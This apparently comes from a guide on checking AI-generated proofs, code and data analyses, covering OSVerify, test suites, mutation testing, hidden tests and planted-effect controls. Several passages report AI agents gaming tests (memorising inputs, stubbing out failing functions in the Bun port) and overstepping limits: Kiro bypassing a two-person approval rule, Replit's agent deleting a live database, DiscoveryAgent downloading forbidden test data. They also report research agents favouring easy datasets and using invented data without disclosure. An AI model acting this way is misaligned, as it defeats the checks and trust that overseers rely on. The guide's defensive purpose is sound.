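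The system scored 30 out of 42, just above the gold-medal cutoff of 29, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its own judges had estimated about 32, and a separate jury of models that graded the proofs afterwards gave about the same total. The entire overestimate came from the two problems on which the system did badly. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot" in model-based verification. The overestimate was small, but adding the separate jury as a further check would not have exposed it.

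### Naming an error

Confirming an error that someone has already pointed out can be much easier than searching a whole proof for one, as with security holes in software.

In one competition problem, a large rectangle is divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. Expert annotators labelled a model-written solution valid even though it falsely claimed that every cut must then run all the way across the large rectangle. Anyone who doubts this claim can test it by drawing a square with one wide rectangle across the top half and two small squares side by side below. No three pieces share a corner, but the vertical cut between the small squares stops halfway up.

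A model can correctly judge that an answer is wrong and still misidentify the error. In tests by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions to hard science questions from flawed ones, but it was worse at identifying the errors. The hardest cases were arguments about Python programs in which the conclusion was right but the reasoning was wrong. The best model identified the problem in 40% of these cases, and human experts in 26%. The experts often disagreed with one another, so some cases may have no clear answer. If a model names the wrong flaw, asking it to repair that flaw may leave the real one in place.

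### How OSVerify works

In October 2026, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, described OSVerify, a system that separates the search for errors from the decision about each one. They designed it for cases where AI systems produce far more candidate proofs than experts can read. The experts still review every proof that passes, so OSVerify is a filter and leaves the final decision to them. It works in three steps:

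1. One model, the *proposer*, looks for errors in the whole solution, then in each of two parts, then in up to four smaller parts. It always sees the full problem and solution as well as the part it is working on. The system combines all the errors it reports and drops exact duplicates.
2. Another call to a model, the *validator*, receives the problem, the solution and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is not real, real but minor, or substantial enough to invalidate the solution. The system repeats this 16 times for each proposed error.
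3. The solution's score is the largest share of "substantial" verdicts that any single error received. The system rejects the solution if the score reaches a chosen threshold, t.

In symbols, the rejection rule is

max(s₁, s₂, …, sₖ) ≥ t

where sᵢ is the share of validator runs that call error i substantial. Suppose the proposer finds three possible errors, which receive 2, 5 and 13 "substantial" verdicts out of 16. The solution's score is 13/16, so a threshold of 12/16 would reject it and a threshold of 14/16 would pass it. The rule uses the largest share because one fatal error is enough to invalidate a proof, whereas any number of trivial complaints should not. If the proposer finds nothing, the score is zero and the solution passes.

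Someone doing this by hand can also use the proposer's instructions. They require the model to quote the exact text it objects to, explain why that step fails, and show how the failure affects the conclusion, while leaving out gaps that a competent reader could easily fill. The user can then give each objection to a fresh conversation, along with the problem and the full answer, and ask whether the objection is substantial, minor or not real.

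"One-sided" in the paper's title refers to how the threshold is set. Correct proofs are rare in these problems, and rejecting one could mean losing a discovery. Nie and colleagues therefore first limit the false negative rate (FNR), the share of valid solutions that the system rejects, to 5% for example. Within that limit, they try to maximize the true negative rate (TNR), the share of invalid solutions that it rejects.

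The olympiad system makes the opposite trade-off by blocking a proof if it receives a single negative judgement. This works there because the system can produce more proofs when it rejects a good one. When Nie and colleagues applied a similar rule to 16 verdicts on whole solutions, it rejected more valid solutions than the 5% limit allowed in most of their tests.

### How well OSVerify filters proofs

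Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on three sets of solutions already labeled valid or invalid. Putnam100 has 50 valid and 58 invalid solutions to problems from an American university competition. Hard2Verify has 37 valid and 163 invalid solutions to other competition-level problems. FirstProof-Eval has 35 valid and 59 invalid solutions to research problems from First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians. They did not give the checking models the reference solutions or the results of any formal proof checker.

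They chose two fairly weak models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5-mini, on purpose. The strongest models might have solved some of the problems themselves, and the researchers wanted to imitate work that is too hard for the checker to do. The table gives the percentage of invalid solutions that each method rejected while rejecting no more than 5% of valid ones:

| Model and method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
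|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, one verdict | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, vote of 16 verdicts | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |
| gpt-5-mini, one verdict | 0 | 66.3 | 0 |
| gpt-5-mini, vote of 16 verdicts | 58.1 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| gpt-5-mini, OSVerify | 82.9 | 85.7 | 60.0 |

A zero means the method could stay within the 5% limit only by passing everything. Each vote judged the whole solution, and the system rejected the solution if the share of "reject" verdicts reached a threshold.

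OSVerify beat the vote in every column, but the size of the gain varied a lot. Nie and colleagues report that it reduced the number of invalid solutions needing review by an average of 46% for gpt-oss-120b. The same calculation gives about 35% for gpt-5-mini, which gained very little on Hard2Verify. Training the validator on 1,687 labelled examples of proposed errors raised gpt-oss-120b's average reduction to 57%, but most of the improvement was on Putnam100, and many of the training examples came from earlier problems in the same competition.

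More voting did not close the gap. With gpt-oss-120b, going from 16 to 64 verdicts per solution left the vote's rejection rate almost unchanged, at about 40% on Putnam100 and 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval. Extra verdicts give a more precise estimate of how often the model rejects a solution, but they don't change how the model judges it. OSVerify did better than voting even when both used the same amount of text, but it uses a lot, about 187,000 tokens (pieces of words) per solution on Hard2Verify.

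### How many proofs the experts still have to read

The number of proofs that experts have to review for each valid one that the filter keeps is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

where p is the share of solutions that are valid. The 1 is the valid solution itself, and the fraction is the number of invalid solutions that pass for each valid one that passes.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate proofs are valid, and a filter rejects 5% of the valid ones, leaving 47.5 on average. Without the filter, experts would read 20 proofs for each valid one. Voting with gpt-oss-120b had a true negative rate (TNR) of 35.9% on FirstProof-Eval. At that rate, about 609 of the 950 invalid proofs also pass the filter, so experts read 13.8 proofs for each valid one. With OSVerify's TNR of 58.0%, 399 invalid proofs pass and experts read 9.4 proofs for each valid one.

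That saves about a third of the experts' work. But only about 11% of the proofs that pass in this example are valid, so someone who used OSVerify as a final check would accept mostly invalid proofs. Because so few candidates are valid, the filter would have to reject more than 95% of invalid proofs for most of the passing proofs to be valid.

### How far to trust the figures

Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used to measure performance, which tends to make results look better than they would on new solutions. The sets were also small. On FirstProof-Eval, the 5% limit allowed the system to reject only one of the 35 valid solutions, so a single unusual proof could have changed the threshold considerably.

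They checked this problem on Putnam100 by choosing the thresholds from 100 valid solutions to other problems. With thresholds meant to reject at most 5% of valid solutions, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones, while voting rejected no solutions. This is good evidence that OSVerify's advantage isn't just a result of how they chose the thresholds. But they did not repeat the check on the research problems, where it would matter most.

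Putnam100's valid solutions are the official ones, and models wrote all the invalid ones, so a checker might tell them apart partly by differences in style unrelated to correctness. FirstProof-Eval mixes solutions by people and several AI systems, which probably makes its lower figures a better guide to research use.

Some of the labels were also wrong. The solution with the mistaken claim about rectangles came from Hard2Verify, whose expert annotators had originally labelled 42 solutions valid. Nie and colleagues re-examined those 42 and relabelled five as invalid, and a human expert confirmed the changes.

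OSVerify's main limit is that the validator can only confirm errors that the proposer finds. The same model usually does both jobs, so an error it can't detect will pass no matter how many times the validator runs. On Hard2Verify, OSVerify had nearly reached this limit before any training, which is probably why training the validator did not help there.

### Mistakes in research papers

Nie and colleagues also tried OSVerify on current mathematical research, using the strongest commercial models to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each presenting a claimed solution to a central problem in its field. OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's internal models had missed, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after corrections. This is a stronger result than finding errors in weak models' competition answers, but the researchers don't report the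 number of false alarms, so readers can't tell how much expert time a similar review would take.

They then combined OSVerify with an AI system that searches for proofs, and together the two proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a theory that connects several areas of mathematics. OSVerify passed the final proofs, and experts later confirmed them. These successes show that a filter like this can support useful work, but they do not measure its accuracy, because a list of successes leaves out any wrong proofs OSVerify may have passed in the process.

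OSVerify reported a mistake in an earlier version of a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers had missed the mistake, and so had 12 rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro, two of the strongest models available. If each round had independently had even a 20% chance of finding it, the chance of all 12 missing it would have been only about 7%. This result is what we would expect if most of the rounds shared the same blind spot, though it is a single example and one of OSVerify's developers also co-wrote the paper.

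## Testing practices in software engineering

A town library charges 20p for each day a book is late, up to £5. The librarian asks a coding agent, an LLM that can edit files and run programs, to change the lending software so that children pay nothing. She can't read code, but she can check the result in other ways. She can compare the new program with the old one, which still works. She can also use the *test suite* the original programmers left, a collection of tests that a computer can run together. Borrowers who pay too much will complain at the desk, and she can put the old program back the same afternoon.

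Software engineers rely heavily on having an earlier version to compare with, existing tests, users who complain about errors, and the ability to undo a change. A researcher who asks an LLM for a new analysis or proof usually has no earlier version or existing tests. Few people will complain if the conclusion is wrong, and it is hard to withdraw once others have built on it. Most software engineering methods also work on code from an LLM, provided the LLM doesn't decide what counts as passing.

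### Tests written before the code

The librarian can begin by writing down a few cases and the results she expects. A book returned on time costs nothing, one 3 days late costs 60p, and one 30 days late costs £5. A child who returns a book 30 days late pays nothing. Like the coffee seller, she should do this before she sees any code.

Many people let the agent write the tests as well. In *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) asked two models for short Python programs, each with at least three tests of its own, and kept the programs that passed. A much larger independent test suite then rejected 5% to 8% of those programs. In each batch of 128 attempts, the screening also threw out between 14 and 43 correct programs, some of them only because the tests called the program by a name that didn't exist. These counts imply that screening raised the share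 of correct programs from 88–93% to 92–95%. The problems were easy, which left little room for improvement, but passing the tests was still only slight additional evidence that a program was correct.

An agent's own tests can be weak even when it has understood the task and isn't cutting corners, because it tests only what it thought of while writing the code. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, planted 46 faults in three small online services to see which tests caught them. A model working in a fresh conversation caught more faults than the builder's tests did, though it occasionally expected a wrong result. A model from a different company caught no more. Three services are too few to rule out a small benefit from switching companies, but a fresh conversation is easy to start and seems to provide most of the gain.

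Sion and April recommend that the second model write its tests from the requirements alone and finish them before it sees any code. It can then read the code and add tests for any weak points it finds, without changing the earlier tests.

### Tests that preserve a fault

A *regression test* records something a program does now and fails if a later change alters it. This is useful when the program is right. But suppose the agent accidentally removes the £5 maximum while changing the children's fees, and the librarian asks a model to write tests for the new code. The model runs the program, which charges £6 for a book 30 days late, and records £6 as the expected result. When a programmer restores the maximum, that test will fail, and the programmer may think the repair has broken something.

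The table shows what four different tests would do before and after the repair:

| Test | Program without the maximum | Repaired program | Effect of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days late costs £5 | Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault |
| 30 days late costs £6 | Passes | Fails | Preserves the fault |
| 3 days late costs 60p | Passes | Passes | Can't detect this fault |
| 3 days late costs 50p | Fails | Fails | The test itself is wrong |

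Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, counted how often models write each kind. They took 145 pull requests (proposed code changes) from three large Python projects. They planted small faults in the changed code and kept those that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. A model then received the old code and the faulty new code, wrote tests for the changed lines, and revised them up to six times until they passed.

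Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests preserved the fault, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. In ordinary use, even the revealing tests would be lost, because existing tools discard any test that fails on the current code. After several later changes to the project, 83% to 91% of the fault-preserving tests still passed only on the faulty version. When the researchers put the faults from many pull requests into one copy of the code, the project's own tests detected 14% to 30% of them.

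The researchers chose artificial faults that the existing tests had missed. The percentages therefore describe what happens after a faulty change gets through and nobody checks the new tests. They don't measure how often an ordinary change ends up with a test that preserves a fault.

Konstantinou and colleagues, cited by Charoosaei and colleagues, found that model-written tests tend to record what the code does instead of what it should do. In a follow-up study of short programs, writing tests from faulty code lowered the share of faults the tests detected from 25% to about 14%. Hamidi and colleagues found that hiding the code from the model helps.

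### Tests of what must be refused

Requests for software usually describe what people should be able to do, and tests tend to check only that. For example, a librarian testing an online loan system will probably check that borrowers can see their own loans, but is less likely to check that they can't see anyone else's.

The program needs an access check, a piece of code that decides whether to show a record to the person asking. If the check is missing or works backwards, this is what happens:

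| Access check | The borrower asks | A stranger asks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Shown | Refused |
| Missing | Shown | Shown |
| Inverted | Refused | Shown |

A test in which the borrower asks catches the inverted check but not the missing one, while a test in which a stranger asks catches both errors. The librarian still needs both tests, because a program that refuses everybody would pass the stranger's test.

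Lovable, a service that builds web applications from written descriptions, is a well-known example. In 2025, a security researcher reported about 170 Lovable applications whose databases let outsiders read or change records because access rules were missing or too loose. In early 2026, another researcher reported a single Lovable application with an inverted access check, which blocked logged-in users and admitted everyone else. People often describe an inverted check that affected more than 170 applications, but that account seems to combine the two incidents.

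In either case, the builder could have found the fault by requesting a private record without logging in. The missing rules were especially easy to overlook because those applications worked normally for their owners. The inverted check also turned away legitimate users, so it should have been more obvious, but only to someone who tried that part of the application while logged in.

One such test covers only one way of reaching the data. For a service that stores documents, Sion and April's example requires that no user can reach another user's documents by direct request, list, search or export. It also requires the service to reject expired logins and never return a deleted document. The example leaves a person to decide whether an administrator may read everything.

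### Comparison with the old version

The old program is close to a reference solution for everything that isn't supposed to change. The librarian can run both versions on last year's returns and list every fee that differs. If only children's fees differ, and those are all now zero, the change has probably worked. If an adult's fee differs, either the new program is wrong or the old one was.

This is a differential test in which one of the programs has been used for years, but the two versions can still share a mistake. If the old program has always charged people for days when the library was closed, the new one will probably do the same. Last year's returns may also lack a rare case, such as a borrower who turned 18 while a book was overdue.

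Before repairing a fault, engineers write a *reproduction test*, which should fail on the old version and pass on the new one. They run it on the old version to confirm that it fails, because a test that passes on both is no evidence of a repair. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies, recommends reporting the result of the reproduction test separately from those of the regression tests. A change can fix the reported problem but break something elsewhere, or fix only the example used in the test.

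### Deliberate faults

A long test suite can still miss important faults. To find out what a suite would catch, engineers make copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small deliberate fault, and run the tests on every copy. If a mutant passes all the tests, the suite may have a gap.

Suppose the library's program charges £5 if a book is more than 25 days late and 20p a day otherwise:

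| Version of the program | Fee after 3 days | Fee after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60p | £5 |
| Daily charge changed to 30p | 90p | £5 |
| Maximum changed to £6 | 60p | £6 |
| "More than 25 days" changed to "25 days or more" | 60p | £5 |

A single test for a book 3 days late catches the change to the daily charge but not the change to the maximum. Adding a test for 30 days catches both. No test can catch the last mutant, because the charge for a book exactly 25 days late is £5 under either rule. Mutants like this are harmless, but no method can identify all of them automatically, so someone has to check the mutants that pass every test.

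Mutants also can't expose a requirement that the program leaves out entirely. If the agent omitted the rule for children, the code has no such rule to alter, so the tests could catch every harmful mutant while the library still charged eight-year-olds. The librarian's own list of cases would catch the gap.

### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Researchers have used mutants to measure how often AI-written code passes its tests but is still wrong. Most of this work uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems from real Python projects. An agent writes a patch (a set of code changes) for each problem. The patch counts as correct if it passes the project's tests, including those the developers wrote for their own fix.

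Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) made these tests stricter in *SWE-ABS*. They had a model write plausible but faulty versions of the developers' patches that still passed the tests. Three models voted on whether each version was wrong, and a model then wrote new tests to reject those judged wrong. They loosened any new test that rejected a version judged correct. They then ran the stricter tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but the stricter tests rejected 2,184 of them, about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

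One task involved Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The patch had to send a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches passed it but failed the new test, which used a number as the password. Whether those patches are wrong depends on whether anybody would set a password as a number without quotation marks. The developers' repair handled that case, but the original request mentioned only the new way of sending the password.

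In another, clearer Django example, the task was to change how a function called escape() rewrites special characters. A second function, urlize(), has to turn those characters back before it handles web addresses, so it needed the same change. An agent updated only escape() and passed, because the tests never used urlize(). Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, found this gap when they altered the urlize() part of the developers' patch and it still passed the tests.

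They did the same across SWE-bench Verified, and in 77% of the tasks at least one altered patch passed the original tests. The tests for those tasks can miss errors, but agents' patches may not contain the errors they miss. When Li and colleagues added tests to catch such errors, the success rates of the ten leading agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%. Yu and colleagues found an average drop of 14.6 percentage points across their 30 agents, so the measured drop depends a good deal on how researchers write the extra tests.

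Both teams based their tests on the developers' own patches, and a correct patch can behave differently from those in ways that don't matter. Both teams tried to remove tests that were too narrow, but some of the rejected patches may still be acceptable. A patch that passes the stricter tests may also contain faults that neither team looked for.

An agent's own tests do worse at telling right patches from wrong ones. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks and had 12 coding agents write tests for each task. To succeed fully, a set of tests had to reproduce the problem, accept every correct patch and reject every wrong one. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, managed this on 57 tasks, or 9.2%. The standard was demanding because each task had on average 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones.

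The averages are more useful to someone with a single patch to judge. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 89% of wrong patches but accepted only 50% of correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74% of wrong patches and accepted 76% of correct ones. If 60 of 100 patches were correct, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would pass about 30 correct patches and 5 wrong ones, so 87% of the patches that passed would be correct. Opus 4.8's tests would pass about 46 correct patches and 10 wrong ones, so 82% would be correct. A pass from GPT-5.6 Sol's stricter tests is therefore slightly more reliable, but those tests reject half of the correct patches.

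Lu and colleagues took the official tests as the standard of correctness, after removing tasks whose tests looked weak. When an agent's tests disagreed with the official ones, it was still sometimes unclear which were right. In one task, only the official tests checked the order of a list of network addresses, and only the agent's tests required an error for an empty setting, but the original problem report mentioned neither requirement.

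### Agents that satisfy the tests without doing the task

An agent that can see the tests and keeps working until they pass may find a way to pass them without solving the problem. Given only the librarian's four cases, an agent could write a program that stores those four answers and returns them. The program would pass every test but fail for a book returned 4 days late, which the tests don't cover. Sion and April cite studies in which agents memorised test inputs, and others in which agents deleted or got around tests that conflicted with the instructions.

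A faulty program can affect its own test results if it also helps run the tests. Wu and colleagues describe this problem in an early program-repair experiment on PHP, a programming language, where the repaired version of PHP helped run the tests used to judge it. Even an accurate report of "no failures" provides little evidence if the computer skipped half of the tests, so it helps to check how many ran.

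Engineers guard against these problems with hidden tests, which the agent never sees. Sion and April measure the difference as

gap = P(passes the visible tests) − P(passes the hidden tests)

If an agent's programs pass the visible tests 95% of the time and hidden tests of the same requirements 70% of the time, the gap is 25 percentage points. The librarian could give the agent four cases and hold back six others. A program that merely stored the answers to the four would almost certainly fail some of the six.

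Hidden tests lose their value once the agent learns what is in them. When a hidden test fails, Sion and April suggest giving the agent only an example of the failure, without the test or a proposed solution. The librarian would still need a few unused cases to check the fix. If she has misread the council's rules on fees, her hidden cases will be wrong too.

### Review

Most software projects require someone other than the writer to read a change before accepting it. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) review 296 AI-written patches for three of the SWE-bench Verified projects. Nearly all of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, without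 knowing which patches were AI-written.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection is a noisy signal. After adjusting for this, METR found that the share of AI patches the maintainers accepted was on average 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI patches that passed.

The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to solve the problem or for breaking other code, but they also rejected patches that were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, so we can't conclude that half of them were wrong. A librarian who only needs the right fees may not care about untidy code until somebody has to change it again. The agents had just one attempt, with no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The study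 is good evidence that the tests left out much of what maintainers care about, but weak evidence of how today's agents would do.

Review only works if the agent can't skip it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The agent had inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve such changes.

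### The port of Bun

Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, is a large real example of several of these practices. Jarred Sumner first wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory themselves. In May 2026 he had Claude convert it to Rust, which rules out many memory mistakes before the program runs. He described the work that July in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account isn't independent.

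The Zig version of Bun had more than 535,000 lines of code, and converting it to Rust took 11 days. Nobody could have read all the new code carefully in that time. Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing test suite, which makes about a million checks. The tests are in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so he could run them on the Rust version without rewriting them. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. The suite later passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

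The passing tests are strong evidence that the Rust version behaves like the Zig version in the behavior they cover. They were written before the conversion, so the model couldn't have based their expected results on its own code. They are much weaker evidence about memory errors, which were the reason for the conversion. Sumner lists 13 crashes, leaks and similar faults that his team fixed in one release of the Zig version, even though they already ran the test suite with a memory-checking tool after every change. The suite missed those faults, so it could easily miss new ones of the same kind.

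Rust's compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, fills part of this gap by rejecting many such errors. But programmers can mark sections of code as "unsafe", which switches off some of these protections. The converted program followed the old one closely and still had unsafe sections, which Sumner planned to reduce later.

He also had at least two copies of Claude review each change in separate conversations. They saw only the changed code, and he told them to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code called a library to close a connection, then immediately released the connection's memory. The library would not close the connection until a moment later, so it would have used the memory after its release and then tried to release it again. The code compiled and looked reasonable, but the reviewer found the fault by working out the order of events.

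The agents sometimes did what Sumner had asked without doing what he wanted. When he told them to get the code to compile, they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He reports that both problems stopped within a few hours.

Sumner gives examples of faults that the reviewers caught but no estimate of how many they missed. The same model wrote and reviewed the code, so the reviewers may have missed some faults for the same reasons the writer did. After accepting the Rust version, his team ran 11 more rounds of security review with an AI tool and dealt with what it found. The earlier tests and reviews had therefore not settled whether the program was secure.

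### Release to a few users first

Engineers often give a new version to a small group before everyone else, so that any remaining faults affect fewer people. Bun's Rust version went first into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starting on 17 June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found in July that his copy of Claude Code contained Bun 1.4.0, while the latest public release was still 1.3.14. Other people could install a preview. Sumner wrote that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

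That is reassuring about the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses, since they ran on many people's machines, but it is little evidence about the other parts. Users may also not notice a slow memory leak if they restart the program every day.

The librarian could try the new program at one branch for a week. If a fault affects one return in 1,000 and the branch handles 300 returns, there is a 74% chance that the fault won't occur that week. If it does occur, somebody still has to notice it. A borrower who pays £6 instead of £5 may complain, but one who pays £4 probably won't. She could also keep the old program running in the background and compare its fees with the new ones each evening, so that she doesn't have to rely on complaints.

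Restoring the old program will stop new mistakes, but it won't reverse those that have already happened. The library can refund a late fee, but it can't make a stranger forget what they read in someone else's borrowing record. The old program also doesn't contain any records the agent deleted, so the librarian also needs a separate copy of her records that the agent can't reach. Wang and colleagues describe how a coding agent from Replit deleted a business founder's live database in July 2025, despite orders to change nothing.

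## Checking experiments and data analyses

A head teacher wants to know whether her school's breakfast club helps children read. She gives an LLM the records of 400 pupils, 100 of whom go to the club, and asks for an analysis. In the LLM's analysis, club members' reading scores rose 4 points more over the year than other pupils' did.

Unlike the librarian, who could compare her new program with the old one, the head teacher has nothing to compare this number with. The 4 points could come from a real benefit or from a mistake in the program, and the number would be the same either way.

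It is also the number she was hoping for. If club members had fallen behind by 4 points, she would probably have asked the model to look for a mistake, but good news gives her no reason to look for one. A similar bias arises if a model tries several analyses and reports the best one. Suppose the club has no effect and the model tries 20 independent measures of reading. The usual statistical test wrongly finds an effect 5% of the time when there is none, so there is a 64% chance that it will find one on at least one measure.

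Agents do sometimes check surprising results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. In one run, the agent's finding seemed to reverse when the experiment was repeated on a second model, so the agent checked the statistics and found an error. It might not have checked if the error had supported its finding.

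### Known results and planted answers

The easiest check is to run the analysis on a question whose answer is already known. The head teacher could ask the program for last year's average reading score, which the school has published. If the program gets that wrong, it is probably misreading the records.

Scientists calibrate instruments in the same way. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents, directed by one scientist, that ran X-ray experiments on films of tiny crystals. The scientist gave the agents the nominal distance between the sample and the detector. One agent checked this distance against measurements of silver behenate, a compound with a well-known X-ray pattern, and found it inaccurate.

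Checking a program against a known result tests only the parts of the program that produce that result. The school's average score doesn't depend on who went to the breakfast club, so the program could calculate the average correctly and still mix up the students who went with those who didn't.

The head teacher can test the comparison itself by running it on data with a known difference. She labels 100 random pupils as club members, adds 5 points to each one's improvement, and runs the analysis. She should get a difference of about 5 points. If pupils' improvements have a standard deviation of 10 points, chance will usually move the result by no more than 2.3 points either way.

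Planted answers are especially useful when an analysis finds nothing. Suppose the school had records for only 10 club members and 10 other pupils. Even if the club added 4 points, the usual test would detect the difference only about one time in seven. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents repeatedly dropped promising ideas after similarly small tests. Planting an effect of the expected size first would have shown whether the tests could detect it.

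### Controls that should show no effect

A program that always reports a large effect would pass a test with a large planted effect. So the head teacher also needs a control, a comparison where she knows there should be no effect. She can shuffle the attendance records so that the "members" are 100 random pupils, then run the analysis without adding any points. The difference should be close to zero.

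Shuffling also removes any real differences between the groups, so it can't show whether keen readers were more likely to join. To check that, she can compare the same pupils' progress in the year before the club opened. If the future members were already improving faster, the club can't have caused that earlier difference.

This table shows roughly what each test would report:

| Fault | Attendance shuffled | Attendance shuffled, 5 points planted | Year before the club opened |
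|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Subtracts the scores in the wrong order | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Reports the largest difference among 20 unrelated measures | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Keen readers joined the club | 0 | 5 | 4 |

These figures will vary by chance, so she should repeat the shuffled tests many times and average the results. The repeats also show how often chance alone produces a difference of 4 points. With these numbers, that would happen in fewer than one shuffle in 1,000.

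### Removing the supposed cause

If an analysis gives a cause for a result, removing that cause should change the result. Suppose an analysis credits the food at a breakfast club for its members' improvement, but the club also includes half an hour of quiet reading. If members improve just as much in a term without breakfast, the food probably isn't the reason.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, used this method on Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two AI systems that run experiments and write papers about them. They tested whether the systems would pick easy datasets to make their own methods look good. They offered each system 20 datasets in random order, with the best previous score on each, and asked it to choose four.

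The AI Scientist v2 chose datasets from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47% of the time. When the researchers removed the previous scores, the share fell to 18%, close to the 20% expected by chance, so the scores caused the preference. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list in 82% of runs with the scores and 80% without them. It followed the order of the list, which is a poor way to choose datasets but doesn't favour easy ones.

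Removing the cause can also mean giving a rival method the same advantages. In one run that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the agent's main claim was that its method for controlling a language model's personality worked better than another. The claim no longer held when the agent gave the other method the same training budget.

### Test data in the training set

Suppose the head teacher now wants a program that predicts which pupils will fall behind. She trains it on some pupils' records and tests it on others. If test pupils also appear in the training records, the program can repeat their recorded results instead of predicting them, and its score will be too high. Researchers call this *data leakage*.

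Comparing the two lists of pupils will find exact copies, but leakage can also happen indirectly. To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues invented a task that no model could have seen before, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. They then flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. A program that scored much higher had probably seen the test answers.

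They found no sign that either system had looked at the test answers during training. But in one of 20 runs, Agent Laboratory scored 71%, above the 70% limit, and its code showed that it had used only part of the dataset. In another run, it had made up its own data. The papers from these two runs didn't disclose this. The score on the invented data was below the limit, so only reading the code exposed the problem. The AI Scientist v2 also used partial or invented datasets in five runs.

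A system can also misuse test data after training, by choosing which results to report. If 20 equally good programs are each right 70% of the time, the best score among them on 1,000 test examples will be about 73% by chance. Luo and colleagues tested for this by taking five experiments and swapping only their test scores, so that the one with the best results in training now had the worst test score. Both systems still favoured experiments with high test scores. A user can prevent this by withholding some data from the system until it has chosen its final version.

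Telling an agent not to use the test data isn't enough. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe a research system that downloaded held-out test data, against their instructions, while building a program to predict the effects of mutations. They found the download in the system's records, returned to a saved version, blocked access to the data and repeated the later work. They also excluded a competing system, Kosmos, because it had retrieved the test answers from the internet.

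### Tracing each number to its source

The head teacher should be able to trace the 4 points in the report back to a line of the program's output, and from there to the code and the records that produced it. If she can't, the model may have copied the number from an earlier version, or invented it.

Faults in research are hard to detect from the written report alone. When Luo and colleagues asked an LLM to decide whether research by AI systems contained particular faults, it was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time.

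Queen and colleagues found a larger difference. They took 50 claims from one of their system's projects, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked an AI auditor to find the altered ones. They measured its success with the F1 score, which combines the share of altered claims it found with the share of its flags that were correct. The auditor scored 0.965 out of 1 with the full record of the project and 0.268 with only the report.

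Because the researchers altered the claims after the project had finished, the true figures were always in the record. A fault in the original analysis would appear in both the record and the report, so the auditor could confirm that the two matched without noticing the fault.

They also gave eight people up to an hour each to find errors planted in a paper. The four who had only the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 errors. The four who also had the project's records and an AI auditor to question found an average of 3.5. The groups were very small, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of the records from the benefit of the AI help. Still, the result is a good reason to ask for the records and have a model search them.

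Readers often can't get those records. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 research systems. They found that 83% had public code, but only 38% had public logs or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), which someone would need to reproduce a run.

### When the number is right but the description is wrong

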